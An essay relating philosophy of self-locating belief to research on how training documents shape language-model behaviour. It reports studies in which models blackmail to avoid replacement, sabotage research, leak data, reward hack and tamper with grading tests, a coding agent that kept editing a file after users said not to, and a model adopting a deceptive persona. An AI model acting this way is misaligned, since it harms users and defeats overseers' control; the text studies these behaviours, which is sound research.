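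But Perry says we should expect it only "given normal desires", so his argument doesn't count against Hume. A shopper who enjoyed making a mess could realize the same thing and keep going. In another example, a professor believes that his department meeting starts at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up when he realizes that the meeting starts now. He had wanted to be on time all along. A new belief about who one is can also make an old desire relevant. If descriptions affect models in this way, premise (3), that no desire already present accounts for the change, could easily be false.

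Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, revises a common account of belief, on which to believe something is to think that one lives in a possible world where it is true. Lewis describes this as ascribing a property to oneself. Someone who believes that superglue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in a world has that property or nobody does, but she can also ascribe to herself properties that only some inhabitants have, such as standing in aisle five.

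To show that such beliefs add something, Lewis imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but not another proposition, because he already knew all the true ones.

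Lewis also discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can't learn who he is from the books unless he combines them with what he perceives. If he becomes convinced from reading them that only Lingens could be seeing what he now sees, he can work out that he is Lingens.

A model in training is a little like Lingens if he could perceive nothing except the books, though neither philosopher discusses language models here. It could learn every fact about Pangolin without learning that it is Pangolin. Writing the documents in the first person might not help, because training text is full of sentences that begin with "I", and nearly all of them are about someone else.

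Berglund and colleagues speculate about how a model might still find out what it is. Suppose a paper explains that the developers of a dataset removed any document that shared 2,000 consecutive tokens with another. If a model has learned this and the document it is processing has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, it can infer that the next token will be different, but only if it believes the text comes from that dataset. Such a self-locating belief would improve the model's predictions, so training would tend to preserve it. The researchers concede that a model might first learn to make the same predictions from many examples, in which case it wouldn't need the belief.

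### Whether action needs an "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires self-locating beliefs. In their main example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot" and doesn't want to be. Cappelen and Dever think we can explain his action equally well without any "I". François believes that François is about to be shot and that ducking will save François, and he wants François not to be shot.

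They see nothing special in the supermarket case. According to a review of their earlier book, *The Inessential Indexical*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think it shows only that replacing "I" with another term for the same person may make an explanation of action false. The same is true of ordinary names. Lois Lane may run to meet Superman and not Clark Kent, though they are the same man.

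Cappelen and Dever explain why François ducks while Anais, who has the same beliefs and desires about him, runs for help. Each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to action only when it matches something in that inventory. François's ducking isn't in Anais's inventory. Magidor, who calls the special status of self-locating attitudes a myth, similarly says that Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs and Jill by lifting Jill's. Cappelen and Dever claim only that an agent could work this way, not that people do, but that is enough to refute a claim about every possible agent. They also imagine an absent-minded executive, Stobs, who has no idea where he is or where his beer is. When he wants a beer, assistants who monitor his brain bring him one.

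The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes several replies. José Luis Bermúdez argues that the explanation without "I" must be incomplete, because someone could have all of François's impersonal beliefs and desires and still not duck if he didn't believe that he was François. Critics can answer with an idea from Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), which suggests that each of us has an inner name for the person whose behavior we know how to control directly. This name isn't an indexical, because it always refers to the same person. Yet someone who thought of François under such a name could hardly wonder whether he was François.

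Stephan Torre's objection to the inventory is harder to answer. If Anais had the magical power to perform François's ducking but didn't know it, the action would be in her inventory, yet she wouldn't perform it. Whether an agent performs an action seems to depend on whether she believes it is one of her own.

Torre's example is persuasive about people, who have many possible actions and can be wrong about what they are. A language model's network doesn't have to pick out its own actions, because its only action is to output probabilities for the next token. The sampling program plays the part of Stobs's assistants by choosing a token and adding it to the text. Unlike the professor, the network can't fail to act on time, because it produces an output every time it runs. A language model may therefore be a real example of the kind of agent that Cappelen and Dever had to imagine, if it is an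 agent at all.

### Answering as Pangolin without being Pangolin

The simplest way for a model to act on a description is to write the reply that a chatbot named in the prompt would give. The standard prompt that Berglund and colleagues used referred to the chatbot, Pangolin, in the third person and never addressed the model as "you". They also tried other formats, including one with the question "How would Pangolin respond to this?", one that treated Pangolin as a function in a Python program, and one that began "You are Pangolin".

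To continue the standard prompt in German, a model needs to know whose line comes next and what that chatbot's lines are like. Both are facts about someone in a text. Berglund and colleagues themselves believe that base models at the level of GPT-3 don't know they are language models. If so, these models acted on descriptions without any self-locating belief of that kind, and the amnesiac is a poor analogy for what they did. (The researchers present the experiment as a test of one ingredient of situational awareness, not of self-location itself.)

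The test that mentioned only Pangolin's maker doesn't change this. The model had to work out that Latent AI's assistant is Pangolin, but it could do that without thinking "I am Pangolin", just as a person can work out that Frank's neighbor is the dean without thinking "I am the dean".

Berglund and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment also suggests that what the model learned was tied mainly to the name Pangolin. After rewarding the model for replying in German as Pangolin, they prompted it as Barracuda, which the documents described as speaking French, and as Narwhal, described as speaking Spanish. German became more common in both cases, but the effect was about ten times smaller for Barracuda than for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. If the model had concluded "I speak German", it should have spoken German under all three names.

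A model could also work out from other evidence, without seeing the name, that it is Pangolin. This does seem to require a self-locating belief, or at least the belief that the assistant in the current conversation is Pangolin.

Descriptions of AI systems in general are harder to classify. Tice and colleagues trained models on documents about well-behaved AI, and Kutasov and colleagues used stories about fictional AIs to change what a model expects of AIs other than Claude. A model might reason "AIs accept being shut down, and I am an AI". But it could reach the same behavior from the premise "the speaker in this conversation is an AI", which the prompt usually makes clear. To tell which premise the model uses, researchers could train it on documents about AIs accepting shutdown, then compare its own replies with a story it writes about an unfamiliar robot that it doesn't take to be itself.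 If the documents affected both equally, the model probably hadn't taken them to be about itself.

### Whether a model names itself after its behavior

When Imran and colleagues showed GPT-4o German replies as if it had written them, and asked for its name and how it behaves, it became much more likely to call itself Pangolin and called itself Axolotl less than 1% of the time. But replies full of words beginning with vowels, which are typical of Axolotl, made it less likely to call itself Axolotl than when it had seen no replies. Neither the Albatross test nor any test of GPT-4o mini gave evidence that the model used the replies to identify itself. Axolotl and Albatross take more tokens to write than Pangolin, which might have made those names harder to produce, but Imran and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why the model was also better at describing Pangolin's behavior than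 the others'.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin about half the time even before it saw any replies, so it can't have inferred the name from them. It had just been trained to answer questions about three chatbots, so "Pangolin" may have become a likely answer to any question about a chatbot's name.

The increase after the German replies could come from the model reasoning, roughly, "these replies are in German, Pangolin replies in German, so I am Pangolin". It could also come from an association, if training on the descriptions had linked the name and the behavior so closely that German text activated the name. Such an association wouldn't be a belief the model has about itself. Imran and colleagues suggest questions that would distinguish the two explanations. Only a model that reasoned should be able to say which chatbot would not have written the replies, or whether it is itself named after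 an amphibian.

Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in rounds to write like Axolotl and asked the model its name after each round. It called itself Axolotl increasingly often until the second round, then less often, apart from a jump in the fifth. From the sixth round, the rate was below where it had started. Over the same training, the model's behavior became more like Axolotl's.

If the belief "I am Axolotl" had sustained the behavior, we would expect the two to decline together. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting the earlier documents, as models often do during further training. The belief could still have helped at first, but by the end the examples seem to have maintained the behavior without it.

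### "Claude" and "you"

Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on documents about Claude what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the models answered differently. The difference persisted when the researchers added example conversations in which the assistant's answers fit the constitution. They also found it in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished model released in late 2025. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude persona.

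That is a natural reading, since a model in the amnesiac's position would know a lot about Claude without applying it to itself. But "Claude" also names a series of models, and much of what a new one learns about Claude concerns its predecessors. It might reasonably think it differs from them. Researchers could check by asking what "Claude, the model answering this question" thinks. If the difference disappeared, the model had probably been unsure which Claude they meant.

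Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which an AI agent has the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used randomly chosen names, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. The researchers think the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverts to how pretraining led it to expect an AI to act in one, while the name Claude keeps it closer to the character that safety training produced.

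A scrupulous person doesn't become less scrupulous when someone calls her by the wrong name. If the model had believed "I don't sabotage research" as she would, the name should have made little difference. Instead, it seems to have applied what it had learned about Claude mainly when the prompt identified the AI as Claude, much as the GPT-3 models applied what they had learned about Pangolin. However, an unfamiliar name might also have suggested that the scenario was fiction, and the model could then have played a part while knowing what it was. A further test could give the AI another name but add that it runs on Claude. If the model then behaved as well as it did under the name Claude, its behavior would depend on which system it took itself to be, and not just on what the prompt called it.

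### What "I" might refer to

The word "I" in "I reply in German" might refer to the trained network (its weights). The sentence would then be about everything the network writes, so it would be false if the network also portrays chatbots who speak French and Spanish. We would expect a belief about the whole network to affect behavior under any name. The results for Barracuda, Narwhal and the renamed Claude suggest that no such belief was the main cause of the behavior.

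It might instead refer to a running instance, the network as it operates in one conversation. Perry describes a hiker who gets lost in a wilderness he wrote a guidebook about. He knows the best route out from Gilmore Lake, but he doesn't move until he realizes that the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake. Training documents can't mention a particular conversation that hasn't happened yet, so an instance would have descriptions from training, as the hiker has his guidebook knowledge, but would have to work out from its prompt which ones apply to it. A self-locating belief would then be only part of what motivates the German reply. The instance would also need some desire, just as the hiker wants to get out of the wilderness.

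"I" might instead refer to the character. When Pangolin says "I reply in German", the belief is Pangolin's belief about itself. On the persona account, the network needs only a belief about Pangolin. A belief about oneself would motivate the reply only if Pangolin is an agent. The difference between "Claude" and "you" might even arise because the model takes one word to refer to the character and the other to refer to whatever is answering.

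The intention reading depends most on which of these is right. An intention is about one's own future actions, so a model that has learned only that Pangolin replies in German doesn't intend to reply in German, however reliably it does so. The besire reading has a similar problem. Millikan's university catalog gets a professor to hold office hours only if she knows that she is one of the professors. The prediction reading avoids the problem because it requires only a belief about somebody else. The persona reading also avoids it, as far as the network is concerned.

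Even clear evidence that a model took a description to be about itself wouldn't show that this belief motivated it. It is easy to define the issue away. In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues offer a formal condition for self-locating knowledge:

if M knows that output ŷ would earn it the highest reward for prompt x, then M(x) = ŷ

Here M is the model and M(x) is its output. They don't claim that their formalization is especially good, and it would be a bad one for testing Hume's theory, because a model that knew exactly what it was but didn't care about reward would fail the condition and count as lacking self-locating knowledge. Similarly, Brad Pitt might recover his memory and still not take his medication, because he dislikes the side effects. To keep knowledge and motivation apart, researchers would have to ask the model questions that test whether it knows which system it is, such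 as who made it or which of two transcripts it wrote, and measure separately whether it acts on the description.

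## How strongly do documents about AI behavior change it, and does the change last?

In 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that people who write about dangerous AI may be helping to create it. Models train on a great deal of fiction and research in which AI systems deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model that learns from this text to expect AI systems to behave this way may do the same when a prompt casts it as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

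Turner calls the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's news article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but thinks the mechanism is probably real. Much of the misconduct researchers have seen in models closely resembles misconduct people had already described online. Those people may have predicted it correctly, researchers may be finding only what they expect, or the descriptions may have caused it. A science fiction author who commented on the article preferred the first explanation. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, so real systems could come to resemble fictional ones without having read about them.

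Documents about AI have plausibly changed the behavior of at least one real product. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because its training data included the research transcripts. Anthropic needed extra measures to remove the behavior. But the transcripts were demonstrations of deception, so we can't infer from this case what descriptions alone would do.

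### Documents about Claude and its rewards

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues directly tested the effect of descriptions in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They had a model write two sets of documents. In one set, Claude aims to do what users intend and never reward hacks. In the other, Claude aims above all to maximize its reward and reward hacks whenever it can. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length, but neither contained an example of Claude doing it.

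The researchers trained base models of several sizes on either the negative or the positive documents. They then gave the models tasks such as writing a persuasive phone review, where exaggerating the phone's merits would count as reward hacking. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the negative documents and fell to 3.5% after the positive ones. In a base version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the negative documents and fell to 2.9% after the positive ones. Some results didn't fit this pattern. For example, the negative documents had no effect on one of the larger models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

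These rates are rough because a harmless answer could meet some of the criteria, for example by using pretentious language. More serious misconduct was much rarer. After light further training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on negative documents tried to tamper with the tests used to grade its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set of documents.

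The models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. In the largest model, the share of responses that included reasoning about how to earn reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the negative documents. It also rose to 2.2% after the positive documents, even though reward hacking fell. Some positive documents included the argument that doing what the user intends is the best way to maximize reward, which may have increased reasoning about reward while reducing reward hacking.

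The negative documents describe Claude as wanting to maximize its reward and believing that reward hacking is the most efficient way to do so. This matters for the dispute about Hume because, if training gave the model that desire, the experiment isn't a case of belief motivating by itself. If the model learned only that Claude has the desire, we still need to explain why knowing about the desire led the model to act on it.

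Hu and colleagues applied several realistic kinds of post-training to the Haiku models. All of them reduced test tampering to about zero, and all but one removed the increase in deception. After that one, deceptive reasoning was still at 1.5%, up from 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every kind, though some may be due to chance. The positive documents still reduced reward hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after training on example conversations. The researchers think this is because example conversations come from outside the model, while reinforcement learning works with replies the model already produces. Developers normally use both, which would probably weaken the effects further.

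A description may also have an effect that appears only after further training. The researchers took models that rarely reasoned about reward after post-training and trained them in an environment that rewarded exploits. All of them reward hacked more, but those that had been trained on the negative documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Similarly, the LLaMA model learned to reply in German only if it had already been trained on Pangolin's description.

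Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They trained on roughly 90 to 150 million tokens about a single subject, all at the end of pretraining. That is far more concentrated than any text about itself that a model would normally be trained on.

### Pretraining on good and bad examples of AI

To test Turner's hypothesis more directly, Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained the default model on ordinary web text. For another model, they removed documents about AI, which were about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

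The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts, and wrote an average of about 2,800 documents per question on each side. These documents, such as news stories, research papers and film summaries, explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

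The researchers also trained versions with the synthetic documents included only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training. This used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
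|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Negative documents at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Positive documents at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the default model's 45% shows only a weak preference for good conduct. It was also the model most influenced by the order of the two options. The rise to 51% with negative documents may therefore mean that the model became indifferent rather than inclined toward misconduct. Indifference can't explain the 74% in the model that read negative documents last. The positive documents had a large effect no matter when the model read them, including on the held-out questions.

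The filtering result supports Turner's hypothesis, since the model behaved better after training on less text about AI. But the filter also removed technical writing about AI and other documents, such as a news report about a public discussion of military ethics, so we can't attribute the improvement specifically to removing depictions of evil robots.

Tice and colleagues say the questions are meant to show how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. When a base model chooses "A" or "B", it is predicting an action without carrying it out. The fall from 45% to 9% is therefore strong evidence that the documents changed the model's predictions about AI systems, but weaker evidence that they changed its conduct, which is premise (2) of the argument against Hume.

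### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, using more than two million example conversations and about 270,000 comparisons between better and worse replies. This narrowed the differences, but the model trained with positive documents throughout still did best, at 13% compared with 35% for the default. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%.

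Oddly, the model that had read negative documents throughout now did better than the default. It chose the misaligned action 27% of the time on questions with matching documents and 19% on the held-out ones, where the default model chose it 29% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that meeting bad behavior early may make it easier for post-training to target. This explanation would also have to account for why negative documents did lasting harm when the model read them at the end. The model's misalignment also fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still reading negative documents, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that. They had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

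The remaining effects were fairly durable. When the researchers trained the finished models on 1.9 million more conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions, misalignment stayed at roughly the same level as after post-training. An early draft reported that the models drifted back toward their pretraining behavior, but the researchers withdrew that claim after a longer test.

But better ordinary training might achieve much the same thing. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size that hadn't trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time. Fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped much less than documents about situations like those in the test.

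### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents and another on 230,000 negative ones, with each set totaling about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning post-training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

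On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy given positive documents scored best and the one given negative documents scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies scored much better than the original models had. The differences were also smaller on the textbook questions.

On seven tests of chat behavior, the copies with positive and negative documents usually scored similarly. The copy with positive documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the copy with negative documents did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term well-being. Surprisingly, both did at least as well as the copy without documents on every test. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies didn't differ significantly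 on average.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make misconduct more salient to the model, which may help it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. A member of the team that made the documents agrees that salience probably explains most of the effect in this experiment. More reinforcement learning also improved scores on every chat test except blackmail, and by more than the choice of documents did. This happened even though the model was rewarded for solving problems, not for good conduct.

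### Why the two studies differ

OpenAI and Tice and colleagues disagree less than they first appear to, because both found that the documents changed answers to the multiple-choice questions in the expected direction. In its chat and agentic tests, OpenAI found little consistent difference between the effects of positive and negative documents. Tice and colleagues ran no comparable tests, and their small models couldn't have handled agentic tasks. If the questions mostly measure a model's expectations of AI systems, the two studies suggest that documents change those expectations more easily than the model's behavior.

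Several other differences could have contributed:

- OpenAI trained on the documents without any ordinary text mixed in. Such training can leave a model preoccupied with its topic, and a preoccupation with misconduct might have similar effects whether the AI in the documents behaves well or badly.
- Tice and colleagues' post-training included safety examples but no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's had reinforcement learning but no safety training. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the effects, although the difference on the multiple-choice questions survived it.
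- OpenAI's model already did well on the questions, so positive documents had less room to improve it. It also reasoned before answering, whereas the small base models chose a letter immediately.

The stage of training explains less, because OpenAI used its documents late in training, when such documents had the largest effect on Tice and colleagues' base models, with only about 500 million tokens. The choice of documents is more likely to matter, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

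### The case that later training matters more

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. Tice and colleagues used it as a source, including for the question about designing a successor. Some readers told the AI Futures Project that such stories could bring about the outcome they describe. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining influences a model's values much less than post-training does. Claude doesn't act like the Terminator, and it seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care less about these things. When Claude flatters users, it is more likely because training rewarded flattery than because it read about flatterers.

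The group expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to matter more and more. It cites an AI coding agent that kept looking for ways to edit a file after its users told it not to, apparently because it was so focused on finishing the task. The group says it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing power to its influence on a model's values.

Discussing Hu and colleagues' experiment, the AI Futures Project argues that training on a concentrated set of documents makes their claims far more salient than scattering the same claims through pretraining. It also argues that even simple post-training removed the tendency to reward hack, but this is somewhat overstated because weaker effects remained, including some on flattery. Tice and colleagues' later results support the point about salience. Negative documents made the finished model worse when they came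 at the end, but not when they were spread throughout pretraining, as stories about AI normally are.

OpenAI's experiment gives some reason to doubt that models fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. A reader had objected that they may do this, and thought that chatbots that encourage users' delusions act like the flattering schemers of literature, such as Iago. The experiment's post-training included no safety examples, so its agentic tests were this sort of situation. If the models had fallen back on the AI characters in their documents, the copies trained on good characters should have behaved differently from those trained on bad ones, but on average they didn't.

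An expert whom the AI Futures Project consulted was more worried about research describing a specific model than about general writing on AI, because a later model might identify with that model. The Claude 4 case fits this concern. The group says developers can still filter or label the text they train on, so writers don't have to stop discussing the risks.

### When later training overrides a description

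When post-training changes a model's behavior, it may have removed the belief that the documents created, or it may have left the belief in place and changed something else. These possibilities have different implications for Hume's theory, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* provides evidence about which of the two happens.

The researchers invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. Many of these documents also showed dispatchers applying the rules. They then trained the model on 8,192 sample assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the charter later conflicted with saving money, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when they replaced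 164 of the sample assignments with ones that broke the charter to save money, the rate fell to 13%.

In conversation, however, both versions showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. So the additional examples changed the model's behavior without visibly changing its knowledge of the charter or how it described itself.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in another model, Gemma 4 26B, even though the rewards favored neither motive. Training on the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% when the researchers then trained the model on sample assignments, but by only 8% when they then used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell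 whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

A Humean can easily explain this by saying that the model still believes dispatchers like itself follow the charter, but has acquired a stronger desire to save money. An anti-Humean can reply that the belief still motivates the model, but too weakly to prevail. Both explanations fit the finding that the model trained on the 164 examples followed the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. The results are harder to reconcile with the view that the self-description is an intention, because a model that intended to follow the charter should usually have followed it, and this one seldom did, though it kept endorsing the charter.

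The persona reading would explain why so few examples outweighed so many documents. Suppose a charter-following dispatcher would break the charter to save money 1% of the time and a profit-seeking one 99% of the time. Each example of breaking it then multiplies the odds that the model is portraying the profit-seeker by 99, so three examples multiply them by nearly a million. The other sample assignments don't affect the odds, because both characters would have made the same choices. But a model that had come to portray a profit-seeker should also have started to talk like one, unless the character was a hypocrite.

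The prediction reading explains the mismatch better. The examples taught the model what usually comes next in a list of ship assignments, but not what comes next in a conversation about its values. So the model could predict the cheaper crew in the list and praise for the charter in the conversation. But this makes its endorsement of the charter less informative, because the endorsement shows what the model predicts will be said in conversation and may not show what it predicts it will do.

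### When negative descriptions improve conduct

Training on more documents that say AI systems misbehave doesn't always make a model behave worse, though it should if that belief were enough to motivate misbehavior. Hu and colleagues found that it did in most of their base models, as did Tice and colleagues when the documents came last. But when negative documents were used throughout pretraining, the finished model behaved better than one trained without synthetic documents, and in OpenAI's chat tests negative documents helped about as much as positive ones.

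Humeans have a natural explanation for this, because the same belief can serve opposite desires. A new cashier who reads a manual on how cashiers steal could use it to steal, but if she wants to be honest, she can use it to learn what to avoid and what might look suspicious. Similarly, negative documents could give a model a clearer idea of misconduct, and post-training could then give it a desire to avoid misconduct.

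This explanation fits Tice and colleagues' models well, since their post-training included many safety examples. It is less convincing for OpenAI's models, which had no safety training, because it is unclear where else they would have gotten a desire to avoid misconduct. OpenAI also suggests that the negative documents may have made models better at recognizing when researchers are testing them, which would have improved their scores without improving their behavior outside the tests.

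## Are descriptions enough without demonstrations?

If a belief can motivate by itself, a model that learns from documents how it behaves should start behaving that way without seeing an example. Berglund and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in 2023, when paraphrased descriptions alone gave 17% accuracy. Most later studies combined documents with demonstrations, and several also measured the effect of each separately.

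Testing descriptions without demonstrations would not settle the dispute about Hume. Descriptions could fail alone even if Hume was wrong, because a belief might motivate too weakly to show up in a test. They could also succeed if Hume was right, because the model may already have a desire to predict text. We can learn more from the studies about what demonstrations add. A Humean can say that demonstrations give the model a desire, and documents give it beliefs about how to act on that desire. An opponent can say that demonstrations only show the model that it is writing the replies of the assistant in the documents, so its beliefs about that assistant apply.

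### How far documents get alone

Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing whether documents alone can reduce serious misconduct. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it, then on a small set of generic chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation. In the test, an AI agent learns from company emails that a man named Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. The documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although nobody had written the stories with blackmail in mind.

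Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Because the stories portray good conduct, description alone accounts for only part of the improvement.

The gains also persisted when Kutasov and colleagues put a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Their training environments targeted harmlessness, so the rewards favored the same conduct as the documents. OpenAI found no consistent benefit from its documents after reinforcement learning, but it rewarded the model for solving mathematics and coding problems. The result from Kutasov and colleagues shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but not that the documents would have kept their effect if the rewards had not favored the same conduct.

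Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. We would expect this if the belief was changing their conduct, but the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, which could have improved both recall and conduct. Reinforcement learning later improved the models' factual recall without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported a clearer gap between what a model can recall about its traits and how it behaves. Its researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented forum threads, emails and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. To test recall, they asked abstract questions, such as what three important values are, and scored how well the answers matched the traits. Training on documents raised these scores much more than training on demonstrations did,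 but the early models trained on documents didn't reliably show the traits in conversation.

Later sets of documents worked better, after the researchers began deciding in advance which trait each document would show, how Gemini would show it, and why the action was an example of that trait. Those documents improved scores on most of the four safety tests, while demonstrations improved scores on all of them. The researchers didn't test the changes one at a time, so we can't tell which helped the model act on what it knew.

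In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that training on documents worked much better than training on demonstrations. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small post-trained model, on documents that associate being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant with compassion for animals, and another copy on questions paired with compassionate answers. On 26 questions about animal welfare, graded by another model, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the copy trained on demonstrations scored 40%.

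However, the first copy had trained on 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the second on only 0.19 million, partly because the second learned only from the answers, not the questions. The advantage also didn't last. After 2,500 unrelated example conversations, the first copy scored 47.9% and the second 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The second copy had improved without any more training on animals, which suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

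Still, the 77% result shows that documents can change an assistant's answers a great deal without demonstrations. A Humean can easily explain this by saying that post-training had already given the model whatever desire it has to be a good assistant, and the documents told it that good assistants care about animals. In a separate experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI systems had a larger effect than documents that praised concern for animals without mentioning AI. That fits both the Humean explanation and the opponent's view that a description has to be connected to the speaker.

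### The same demonstrations, different values

Li and colleagues found that documents can determine what a model learns from its demonstrations. They wrote two Model Specs that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one, the model values affordable things, and in the other, it values things associated with American culture. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

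This is awkward for a Humean who thinks that demonstrations supply the desire and documents supply only the belief. Both copies saw identical demonstrations, so the difference in their values must come from the documents. The Humean can reply that both copies learned from the demonstrations to want whatever the assistant wants, and learned from the documents what that was. But unless there is independent evidence of that general desire, the Humean has added it only to save the theory.

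Copies that had read the documents but skipped the cheese conversations showed the new values less strongly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment with six models to find out how much the two kinds of training depend on each other. Its measure is

interaction = T(documents, examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model expresses the value. If each kind of training simply adds its own effect, the result is zero. If documents do more when demonstrations follow them, it is positive.

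The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve comparisons (six models, two values each), barely positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama, it was 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability, while in Mistral's Nemo model it was 0.01 and 0.20. In three of the models, copies given the pro-American documents expressed stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them.

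So documents alone were often enough to change the values these models expressed. But these were preferences and opinions the models stated when asked, and documents probably change those more easily than they change behavior that requires a model to give something up.

### Conduct under the threat of replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of scenarios in which a model can do harm to protect itself or its goal. The model works as a company's email agent and learns that the company may replace it. It can then, for example, leak confidential data or put an employee in danger.

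For this experiment, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations in which the assistant follows the spec. They involved no tools and no threat of replacement. The table shows how often two open models from Alibaba made harmful choices.

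| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither documents alone nor demonstrations alone came close to the result of combining them. For demonstrations, this is clearly true of Qwen2.5, but demonstrations alone had already reduced Qwen3's harmful choices to 14%. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* retested the released models and found that, after both kinds of training, harmful choices were 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, which makes the advantage of combined training over demonstrations alone even smaller for Qwen3.

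Documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer to behave equally well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations left out the assistant's reasoning, but only 10 times fewer if they included it. Even without documents, Qwen3 made almost no harmful choices when the researchers increased the demonstrations to as many as 80,000, but only if the demonstrations included reasoning.

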